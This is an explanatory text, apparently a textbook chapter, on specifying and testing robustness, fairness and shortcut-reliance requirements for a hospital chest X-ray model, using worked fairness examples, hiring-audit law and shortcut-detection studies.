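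Most changes in a hospital or on a road are much larger, and they do not alter each pixel independently. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended verification to camera movements in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. They worked out how each pixel changes as a camera moves in front of a flat surface, such as a road sign, and calculated limits that a verifier can use. The method exposed weaknesses in some of the competition's networks and in a model that recognises runways. It assumes a flat scene with nothing blocking the view, and does not cover effects such as snow or lens flare. A chest is not flat, so the method could not prove that a model is robust to a patient turning or lying down.

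Even a valid proof may not apply to the software that people run. A proof usually treats the model as exact mathematics, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. The sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 in single precision, a common number format, and to 1 in the more exact double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and behave badly only on particular hardware or software. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to this. The risk is smaller for a team that doesn't build such a network on purpose, because its model's results would differ mainly on images very close to the boundary between two answers. The competition also has to handle such cases, and it puts counterexamples that hold only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category.

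A proof could show that tiny pixel changes never remove the X-ray model's flag from a given image. The proof would not cover the next patient's image, and a model that never flags anything would pass. R1 cannot be formally verified, because nobody can express "taken on a portable scanner" as a limit on how far each pixel may change.

### Gathering the test data for R1

The hospital group needs portable X-rays like those the model will be used on. It collects every portable X-ray of an adult over a fixed period, including night shifts, and keeps those taken before anyone inserted a drain. The group includes blurred images because dropping them would make the test easier than actual use. It also includes X-rays without a collapsed lung because it checks for false flags on portable scanners too. For each image, staff record the hospital, the scanner, the patient's position and the exposure.

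Before training starts, the group also sets aside all the portable X-rays from one hospital, which uses a scanner model that no other hospital in the group has. This matters because a model can fail on a scanner that was missing from its training data. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports an example using 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. When training included examples from every scanner, one model detected cirrhosis on the third scanner with an AUC of 0.726. When training excluded that scanner, the AUC was 0.171, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

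The cause was a software error that had cropped the liver out of 115 examinations. On the first two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected examinations came from patients with cirrhosis, so a model could learn that an empty image meant cirrhosis. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had it. After the researchers fixed the error, the two figures were 0.568 and 0.519. The error had therefore raised the score on the usual test, and only the test on an unseen scanner revealed it. Someone in the hospital group also looks at a sample of the X-rays as the model receives them.

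Several other mistakes would make the R1 data invalid:

- **The same patient appears in training and testing.** Pritha and colleagues repeated their study on images of lymph node tissue. One model had an AUC of 0.998 when they split the images at random, and 0.849 when they kept each patient's images together. The hospital group therefore assigns whole patients to one side or the other.
- **The engineers use the test images to make decisions.** Pritha and colleagues warn that they had checked earlier versions of their models on the third scanner, so it was no longer a clean test. The hospital group keeps the R1 images from its engineers until the model is final.
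- **Somebody adjusts the alert threshold on the test images.** On one scanner in the liver study, accuracy for cirrhosis was 39% at the standard cut-off and 74% at a cut-off chosen with that scanner's own labels. If portable scanners need their own alert threshold, the group has to choose it on other X-rays.
- **The labels miss the hardest cases.** Radiologists relabel the images without the patient's notes, but a collapsed lung may not show on an X-ray of a patient lying flat. The panel and the model would then miss the same case, and the test would not count it as an error. Where a patient had a CT scan within a few hours, the group uses it to check the label. It cannot use only such patients, because they are likely to be sicker than the rest.

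The data can also go out of date. If the manufacturer updates the software that sharpens portable images, the R1 result applies to images that the hospitals no longer produce, and the group needs new X-rays.

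## Fairness requirements and their tests

Unlike R1, which sets a fixed figure for one kind of scanner, R2 compares two groups of people, so someone has to decide which of the model's results to compare. The model could flag men more often than women, miss collapsed lungs more often in women, or raise flags that are wrong more often for one sex. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on another, so the choice should start from the harm the requirement is meant to prevent.

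### From a harm to a measure

A missed case harms people who have the condition, so the test for that harm compares sensitivity across groups. A false alarm harms people who do not have the condition, such as a defendant who is detained but would not have reoffended. The test for that harm compares false-positive rates, the share of people without the condition whom the model flags.

Harm from a denied benefit is harder to measure. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it may be able to compare only approval rates across groups. A misleading score harms people when a doctor or judge acts on it, so the same score should correspond to the same risk in every group.

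*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly matches fairness measures to uses. It suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to further review, equal false-positive rates for detention decisions, and calibration for a score that a physician compares with a single threshold.

Each comparison has a standard name. Let $F=1$ mean that the model flags an X-ray, $Y=1$ that it shows a collapsed lung, and $A$ the patient's group. For any two groups $a$ and $b$:

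$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Demographic parity:}\quad & \Pr(F=1 \mid A=a) = \Pr(F=1 \mid A=b)\\
\text{Equal sensitivity:}\quad & \Pr(F=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = \Pr(F=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)\\
\text{Equalized odds:}\quad & \text{equal sensitivity, and}\\
& \Pr(F=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = \Pr(F=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)\\
\text{Calibration within groups:}\quad & \Pr(Y=1 \mid f(X)=s, A=a) = s \ \text{ for every score } s \text{ and group } a
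\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose that the X-ray model produces these results on 2,000 images:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a collapsed lung | 80 | 20 |
| of which the model flags | 72 | 18 |
| Without a collapsed lung | 920 | 980 |
| of which the model flags | 46 | 49 |
| **Share flagged** | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 90% |
| **False-positive rate** | 5% | 5% |
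| **Share of flags that are right** | 61% | 27% |

The model meets equal sensitivity and equalized odds exactly, but it fails demographic parity because it flags men far more often than women. Calibration normally applies to scores, but a flag can be treated as a crude score with two values. Of the 185 flagged images, 90 show a collapsed lung, so the software might label every flag "49% likely". That figure would be too low for men and much too high for women.

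### Why the measures conflict

No adjustment to this model could satisfy all four measures, because collapsed lungs are four times as common in the men. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the condition, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flags that are right. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of right flags to wrong ones in each group is

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

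The last fraction is 0.90/0.05, or 18, for both sexes. The base-rate term is 80/920 for men and 20/980 for women. Multiplying the two gives 1.57 correct flags for every wrong one in men and 0.37 in women. If two groups have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate but different base rates, their flags cannot be equally reliable unless the model raises no false flags. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof along these lines, and Alexandra Chouldechova published an equivalent identity in 2017.

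Even if a model raised no false flags, any cases it missed would make up a larger share of the unflagged images in the group with the higher base rate. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) therefore names only two exceptions to the general result: equal base rates, or a model that separates the cases perfectly.

The same conflict affects scores. For a calibrated score, *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that the two kinds of error are proportional to each other, in a ratio that depends on the base rate. Let $u$ be the average score of people without the condition, and $m$ the average amount by which people with it fall short of a score of 1. Then

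$$m = \frac{1-p}{p}\, u$$

If healthy men and healthy women both have an average score of 0.01, men with a collapsed lung must average 0.885 and women with one 0.51. The two groups can have equal errors on healthy patients and equal errors on patients with a collapsed lung only if both kinds of error are zero.

Making a fairness measure equal for men and women can harm patients. To make women's flags as reliable as men's, the engineers might raise the alert threshold for women until the model flagged only 12 of the 20 women with collapsed lungs and 8 healthy women. The flags would then be right 60% of the time, but the model would miss eight women with collapsed lungs instead of two. Demographic parity would require the model to flag 118 women. At most 20 of them could have a collapsed lung, so at least 98 of the flags would be false, twice as many as now. Even a perfect model would fail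 demographic parity, because it would flag 80 men and 20 women.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* recounts that journalists at ProPublica showed in 2016 that its error rates differed between groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the software was fair by other measures, including equally reliable predictions across groups. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions.

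### Replies to the incompatibility result

One reply is that nobody needs exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting several incompatible measures at once. This is more helpful when the groups have similar base rates. If 5.5% of the men and 4.5% of the women had a collapsed lung, the error rates in the table would mean that 51% of flags were correct for men and 46% for women, a difference many hospitals could accept. If the base rates were 8% and 2%, the difference would be 34 points.

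Another reply, from *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. A flag for a woman would still be less reliable than a flag for a man, but the radiologist could see this from the calibrated score beside it.

Some philosophers question whether every measure belongs on the list. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, and *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) examines whether fairness requires calibration. The case against equal false-positive rates draws on the effects of applying one threshold to everyone. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, two groups had base rates of 50% and 30%. Although the scores were calibrated, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false-positive rate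 at every shared threshold. Lowering the threshold for the other group made the rates equal, but only by giving that group more false positives.

This argument is convincing only where the base rates are trustworthy. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a difference in recorded reoffending partly reflects the policing. No formula can settle whether the base rates are trustworthy, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners have to choose openly between the trade-offs for each use.

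Despite this result, a model can meet a requirement for equal sensitivity alone, like R2, and also have equally reliable flags. This model would do both if the engineers could cut the false flags in women from 49 to about 12 without losing any true ones.

### What the requirement has to fix

After choosing a measure, there are still several decisions to make. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* says a requirement should state whom it protects, which characteristics should not normally count, and which attributes may count even if they lead to unequal results. It gives blindness as an example of a justified attribute, since an authority may refuse a blind applicant a driving test.

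**Groups and combinations.** Suppose a model finds 95% of collapsed lungs in younger women and older men, but only 75% in older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, its sensitivity is 85% for women, men, younger patients and older patients. Only testing the combinations would reveal the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites earlier work showing that audits of a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others, and proves that no finite checklist of fairness measures can certify a model as fair. A team cannot test every combination, partly because the smallest ones contain too few cases, so it should list the combinations it has reason to worry about.

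Testers also need to know who belongs to each group. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to be audited for bias, but EU data protection law restricts collecting the sensitive personal data these audits need. A team should settle early whether it is allowed to hold this data, because it may not be able to recover it later.

**Difference or ratio.** A requirement based on a ratio must say which rate it uses. Sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.85 have a ratio of 0.94, but the miss rates are 0.10 and 0.15, so the model misses cases 1.5 times as often in the second group. The difference is 5 percentage points either way, but differences can make large relative gaps in rare errors look small. False-positive rates of 1% and 3% differ by only 2 points, although healthy people in one group are three times as likely to get a false alarm.

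**Gap or floor.** R2 limits the gap in sensitivity between women and men, so a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 for men and 0.58 for women would pass. A floor, meaning a minimum sensitivity, of 0.85 for each sex would rule out that model, but on its own it would allow 0.99 for men and 0.85 for women. The hospital group decides to use both the gap limit and the floor.

**No group made worse off to pass.** Even the two together leave a loophole. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 0.94 for men and 0.87 for women, a gap of 7 points. The engineers could raise the alert threshold for men until their sensitivity fell to 0.91. The model would then pass, although it would miss 30 more of every thousand collapsed lungs in men and find no more in women. To prevent this, the hospital group compares each new version with the one before the fairness correction:

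$$\text{sensitivity}_{\text{new}}(a) \ge \text{sensitivity}_{\text{old}}(a) - 0.01 \quad \text{for each group } a$$

The one-point allowance covers the small changes that come with any retraining. A team may decide that a larger loss for one group is worth a gain for another, but it should do so knowingly and record why. The separate limit on false flags still applies.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule has become a general fairness standard, although its measure and threshold were designed for employee selection. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and their ratio is 0.8, the minimum the rule allows. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) itself calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

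The rule is a loose form of demographic parity, because it depends only on who gets selected. A tool that picked applicants at random would normally pass if the pool were large enough. A tool that chose the best men and the weakest women in equal proportions would also pass. A tool can also fail the rule when its error rates are the same for both groups. In the X-ray table, the ratio of women's flags to men's is 0.57, although the model is equally accurate for sick women and sick men, and for healthy women and healthy men.

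The rule can still be useful for hiring, because employers rarely know how the people they rejected would have performed and so often cannot measure sensitivity. A low ratio gives them a reason to investigate the tool, but a high ratio does not show that the tool is fair.

The rule's legal status has also weakened. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), part of the US Justice Department, concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC plans to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. However, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that Title VII itself imposes liability for practices with unjustified unequal effects, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still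 sue. Teams that chose a threshold of 0.8 only because of the guidelines may soon need a stronger justification for it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have the tools audited every year and to publish a summary. The audit reports the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. Each group's share divided by the highest group's share is its impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows employers to use a tool with a ratio of 0.3.

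The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, but the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 15 men and 5 women. The ratio in the audit would be 1, but the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, which supports testing combinations. However, an audit with many groups is more likely to have a low ratio, so the 53% does not mean that half the tools discriminate.

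Missing information made the ratios hard to interpret. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. If a tool selected $s$ of $n$ known members of a group, and the group of a further $m$ applicants is unknown, Gerchick and colleagues calculate the possible range as

$$\frac{s}{n+m} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+m}{n+m}$$

If the employer who selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men had another 50 applicants who did not state their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.60, and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. This method makes the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. Under that assumption, 70% of the published ratios that allowed the calculation could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

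The source of the data was sometimes a bigger problem. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that uses little or none of its own data. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random-number generator, and their results don't measure how the tool treats real applicants. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and it does not cover disability or age.

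Few employers seem to have published audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an early search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), which is named for this situation, suggests that employers with poor results may have kept them private because a published audit could help someone sue. If so, the published ratios make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

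New York City did little to check whether companies complied with Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city agency has since gained staff and a more assertive commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

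The law is a useful example of a requirement that lacks some of the eight parts. It specifies a measure but no threshold, allows test data that may not represent how the tool is used, and sets no consequence for a bad result.

### When the label hides the harm

Most of these measures compare the model's output with a label, so they work only if the label means the same thing in every group. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found a case where it did not. To identify patients who needed extra care, many US hospitals used an algorithm that treated the cost of a patient's health care as a stand-in for need. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* reports that the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with equally sick white patients.

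A small invented example shows how such an algorithm could pass a fairness test. Two groups each contain 200 seriously ill patients. In group A, 180 of them have high medical costs. In group B, where people receive less care for the same illnesses, only 120 do. A model flags 90% of the high-cost patients in each group and nobody else:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 200 |
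| High cost | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged | 162 | 108 |
| Sensitivity for high cost | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity for serious illness | 81% | 54% |

The model has equal sensitivity across groups and no false positives when it is tested against cost, but it misses almost half of the ill patients in group B when it is tested against illness. More test data would not help, because every extra patient would have the same kind of label. The testers need a separate measure of illness for at least a sample of patients, and people who know how the groups receive care need to judge whether cost is a fair substitute for illness.

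The hospital group's labels could have a similar fault. If radiologists missed more small collapses in women than in men, more of the women's X-rays would be wrongly labelled healthy. A model that learned to miss the same collapses could still meet R2. The group therefore takes the same precautions with the labels as for R1. It also compares how often CT scans contradict the panel's labels for each sex, since a difference would make the R2 result unreliable.

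### Whether fairness carries over to another hospital

The same model can perform equally well for two groups at one hospital and unequally at another. The X-ray model's sensitivity, as calculated earlier, is 88% where four in five collapses are large and 77.5% where only half are. If four in five are large in both sexes, the gap limited by R2 is zero. At a hospital where four in five of men's collapses are large but only half of women's are, the gap is 10.5 points, more than twice the R2 limit.

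Research on real chest X-rays suggests that this kind of problem is common. Earlier studies found that models can work out demographic information from an X-ray, and that information might then serve as a shortcut. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, a workshop study related to work Yang and colleagues published in 2024, tested five existing methods of removing such shortcuts from models for four diseases. The methods could correct the gaps between groups on the original data, but the improvement often did not carry over to data from five external hospitals. The methods also worsened some other measures of performance, and the researchers ask whether removing the shortcuts is worthwhile.

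Such methods also have a mathematical limit. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that could predict the outcome. In the X-ray example, features that contained no information about sex in either sense could not help detect a collapsed lung.

Fairness may not even carry over between copies of a model trained with different seeds, as the speech recognition models showed. A fairness result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, in the places where it was tested. The hospital group reports R2 for each of its hospitals, including the one it kept out of training, and for all of them together. Another hospital group that wants to use the model will have to run R2 on its own patients.

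### The case for R2

The hospital group chose equal sensitivity because it most wants to prevent the longer wait that follows a missed flag. A false flag moves a healthy patient up the list, which does that patient little harm but can delay others.

Demographic parity would be a poor choice here because it would penalise the model for finding more collapsed lungs in the group that has more of them. Calibration within groups would matter if radiologists saw the score, but they see only the flag. Equalized odds is a more serious alternative, which would add a limit on the difference in false-positive rates between groups. The team left it out mainly because false flags mostly harm the reading list as a whole, which the overall limit on false positives protects.

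That reasoning overlooks how radiologists may respond to false flags. In the table, 73% of the flags on women's X-rays are false, compared with 39% for men. Radiologists who notice this may treat flags on women's X-rays as less urgent. Women with a collapsed lung would then wait longer, even though the model flags them as often as it flags men with the condition, and R2 would not detect the delay. The group decides to report false flags and the share of correct flags by sex, without setting a limit on either, and to ask radiologists during a trial whether they respond differently to flags on women's and men's X-rays.

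R2 also limits the gap in sensitivity only when women have the lower value. A model with a sensitivity of 0.95 for women and 0.86 for men would pass R2 and meet the new floor. The group accepted this because it was concerned that the model would serve women worse, but a limit on the gap in either direction would be easier to defend to the men.

The 5-point limit is still a judgement. At the base rate in the table, a gap of that size means about one extra missed flag for every 1,000 X-rays of women. The clinicians considered that tolerable when a radiologist reads every image, but they would probably want a lower limit for a model used without a radiologist.

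R2 does not cover age, ethnicity or patients with a curved spine, and it counts a small collapse the same as a life-threatening one. It also does not require that an individual patient would have received the same flag if their sex had been different. This condition is the idea behind counterfactual fairness, and it needs a requirement on what the model may rely on.

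## Requirements on what a model may rely on, and their tests

R1 and R2 are about rates in groups of X-rays, while R3 is about what the model would do with a single X-ray if somebody added or removed a chest drain. Counterfactual fairness is similarly about what the model would do if a patient's sex were different.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues gave such requirements a general definition. Let $Z$ be a factor that should not affect the prediction, such as the presence of a drain. Let $X(z)$ be the input that the scanner would have recorded if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, for all but a negligible share of inputs,

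$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'$$

R3 is a looser version of this. It allows a score to change as long as the case stays on the same side of the alert threshold, and it allows 2% of cases to cross it.

Testers cannot check the definition directly on ordinary data, because if a patient had a drain, no X-ray exists of the same chest at the same moment without one. They can make the missing image artificially, as the hospital group plans to do to test R3. They can also use the images they already have to look for a statistical pattern that an invariant model should show.

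### The pattern an invariant model should show

The pattern depends on the causal direction between label and input, and Veitch and colleagues prove three cases. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among examples with the same".

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Label causes input:}\quad & f(X) \perp Z \mid Y\\
\text{Input causes label, with confounding but no selection:}\quad & f(X) \perp Z\\
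\text{Input causes label, with selection but no confounding:}\quad & f(X) \perp Z \mid Y
\end{aligned}
$$

An invariant model can use only the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect. Where the label causes the input, the theorem assumes that this part is connected to $Z$ only through the label. The model's scores for X-rays that show a collapsed lung should therefore have the same distribution with and without a drain. The same should hold for X-rays that show no collapsed lung.

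The second case fits a model that predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, with the review's tone as $Z$. Suppose book reviews tend to be more positive than others, and people who buy books are more generous with their votes. A model that ignores tone should then give positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores. It would be a mistake to compare only the reviews that readers voted helpful. Negative reviews benefit less often from book buyers' generosity, so those voted helpful probably contain more useful detail than the positive ones, and a model that looks only at detail would score them higher.

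In the third case, the label and $Z$ together decide which examples enter the dataset, so the link between them runs through the label again. This case also requires the association to be "purely spurious". Writing $X_Z^{\perp}$ for the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect, the condition is

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp}, Z$$

In words, anyone who knows $Z$ and the unaffected part of the input learns nothing more about the label from the rest of it.

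These patterns are familiar fairness measures applied to scores. If $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex, independence from $Z$ is demographic parity, and independence given the label is equalized odds. Counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. The causal direction therefore indicates which group measure a counterfactually fair model should satisfy. In the invented results for 2,000 X-rays, the model met equalized odds but flagged men more often than women. Because the disease causes the image, equalized odds is the relevant measure, and the unequal flagging is not evidence that the model relies on sex. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether choosing a fairness measure this way is ethically sound.

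The pattern is necessary for invariance under these assumptions but not sufficient, because it describes groups and invariance concerns individuals. If adding a drain removed the flag from ten patients and gave one to ten others with the same diagnosis, the share flagged would not change. Checking for the pattern also cannot show how a model responds to values of $Z$ missing from the data, such as a new type of drain.

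### Training with the right and the wrong pattern

Veitch and colleagues also used the patterns to train models. They added a penalty that grows as a model's scores differ more between values of $Z$, either across all examples or among examples with the same label.

Their first experiment used BERT, an early language model, to predict the ratings of Amazon clothing reviews. They altered common words in each review according to a virtual coin flip, for example turning "the" into "thexxxxx", and then selected reviews so that this marker predicted the rating. To test a trained model, they switched the marker in each review and measured how often the predicted label changed. A reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the matching penalty compares reviews with the same label. It cut the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%, while the other penalty reached 2.8% at best and made the model much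 less accurate. This loss of accuracy is unsurprising because, when the marker and the rating are correlated, scores that track the rating well also differ between reviews with and without the marker.

In a more natural experiment, the models predicted whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, and the test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The matching penalty made models less sensitive to the swaps, but the mismatched one made them more sensitive than models trained with no penalty. A team that copies a fairness penalty from another project without checking the causal direction could make its model worse.

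The experiments also show that this kind of reliance can make a model's predictions worse in use. Without a penalty, the model that predicted helpful votes did worse than chance once the link between tone and votes had reversed.

### Screening cases where the cue and the label disagree

The easiest way to test a finished model is to use existing examples in which a suspected cue points to the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text. The main models in the paper read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words like "never" are more common in contradictions. A language model proposed cues, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. Statistical tests then reduced the list to ten.

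For each cue, the screen keeps only examples that contain it but have a different label from the one it suggests. A model that relies on the cue will still predict the suggested label too often. For the X-ray model, these examples are images with a drain but no collapsed lung, and the warning sign is

$$\Pr(F=1 \mid Y=0,\ \text{drain}) > \Pr(F=1 \mid Y=0,\ \text{no drain})$$

The effect can be very large. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* describes a training set in which 75% of collapsed lungs had a drain and 75% of the other images had none. A model trained on it had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent. On images where only one was present, its AUC was 0.226, so it usually rated a healthy lung with a drain as more likely to be collapsed than a collapsed lung without one. The test set had only 100 images, but chance is unlikely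 to explain such a large difference, especially since it recurred over ten training runs.

The model had also learned something about the disease itself. When the researchers recalibrated its scores separately for images with and without drains, both AUCs were 0.73. A shortcut can therefore dominate a model's output even when the model contains better information.

Screening depends on having enough of these contrary cases. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used the CANDID-PTX collection, where only 1% of images show a drain without a collapsed lung. The paper's test set had 16 such images. Like the earlier comparisons of images with and without drains, this screen cannot prove that the drain itself is responsible.

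### Changing the input

Contrastive tests give stronger evidence that a model uses a cue. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite each text to remove the cue. A program confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked that the correct label had not changed. They counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the tested model's probability for the label the cue suggested by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

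BERT used nine of the ten cues, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples, used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten. A strong correlation in the data is a reason to test whether a model uses a cue, but each model needs its own test.

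The method also passed a check on film reviews, where words that express an opinion correlate strongly with the rating but are part of what the task measures. When the edits removed these words and kept the opinion, the predictions barely changed, and none of the 13 features tested counted as a shortcut.

Text edits are imperfect. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label. An edit can also alter a sentence's length or style, and many edits removed several cues at once, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of any one cue.

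Hospital records are easier to change precisely. The paper that reports the retinal camera experiment also tests models that predict acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every six hours, the models estimated the risk of an injury within the next 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, and the models scored similarly on ordinary test data.

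Doctors diagnose this injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys fail. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning blood test, but staff order extra tests at other hours for patients who worry them. A model could therefore learn from the time of a test as well as its result. To check whether it did, the team shifted the clock times in each record by a fixed amount. In a second version, they also removed every blood test not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

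The models did worse on the altered records, and their scores spread further apart, especially when both changes were made. The changes had very different effects on two models that differed only in their random seed. Many patients crossed the decision threshold in one direction or the other, but they were mostly different patients for each model. In a preliminary follow-up, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so the engineers could have removed that dependence without lowering the score.

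The changes did not completely isolate hospital routine. Kidney function varies over the day, and the removed blood tests contain real information about a patient's health. Some of the drop may come from losing evidence that a doctor would want the model to use.

### Changing what the model encodes

A patient's age is harder to edit in an X-ray than a time is in a record, so Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) changed the model instead in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They trained networks to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) and, as a second task, to predict the patient's age. By varying how the second task affected training, from rewarding information about age to penalising it, they produced 125 models that encoded age to different degrees. They measured the encoding by how accurately a simple predictor could recover age from each model's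 internal features.

They then checked whether models that encoded age more strongly were also less fair, meaning that their sensitivity and false-positive rates varied more with age. The researchers repeated the test on training data with a larger age gap between patients with and without effusion, on data with almost no gap, and on a skin model that recognises acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less fairness. (The paper has the opposite signs, because it measures encoding by the error in predicted age.)

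| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | 0.22 (p = 0.016) |
| Effusion, larger gap | 11.2 years | 0.67 (p < 0.001) |
| Effusion, balanced | Close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 (p = 0.07) |

Brown and colleagues show that finding age inside a model does not prove the model uses age as a shortcut. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the data with the larger gap.

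The acne model was less sensitive for older patients, and the researchers conclude that shortcut learning was probably not the reason. That conclusion is uncertain because the correlation for acne is nearly as large as the one they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, although the two fall on opposite sides of the usual significance cut-off. Other possible reasons for the lower sensitivity are that acne looks different in older patients or that the data contain too few of them.

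The method also requires training many models, so a hospital that buys a finished product cannot use it. It shows whether a training procedure tends to produce models that use a shortcut, but not how strongly a particular model relies on it.

### Deciding which influence is legitimate

These tests all measure influence, but some influences on a model's predictions are appropriate. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women, so a model that ignored sex might serve patients worse. They therefore count the effect of an attribute such as sex as shortcut learning only if it changes the model's fairness without considerably improving its performance. They leave the user to decide how much improvement is considerable.

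*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that influence works badly as the only criterion. It audits driving planners, models that learn from recorded human driving to choose a car's path, by removing each detected object in turn and measuring how far the planned path moves. A planner should react to a car braking ahead, but it may also have learned to slow down near mailboxes, in which case removing either object moves the path.

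To separate them, the researchers add a physical judgement that does not come from the training data. A score $\rho$ between 0 and 1 expresses whether an object could matter to the drive, based on its type, whether it lies in the car's path and how soon the two could collide. In simplified form,

$$\text{suspicion} = \text{influence} \times (1 - \rho)$$

The test used 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner deliberately given two bad habits, one of which was braking for mailboxes. When objects were flagged by influence alone, only 34% of them were spurious. Adding the physical judgement raised this to 95%, and the audit still found 89% of the spurious objects. The test favoured the new score because the spurious objects usually stood off the road, which is what $\rho$ detects.

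In an audit of the published planner SparseDrive on 81 frames of real driving, relevant objects had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the suspicious objects changed the standard error measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed the problem.

The physical judgement can be wrong. The formula for $\rho$ would give a child standing still on the pavement a score close to zero, although a careful driver would slow down. A sensible reaction to the child would then be recorded as a fault in the audit. Anyone who uses such a score has to justify the rule behind it.

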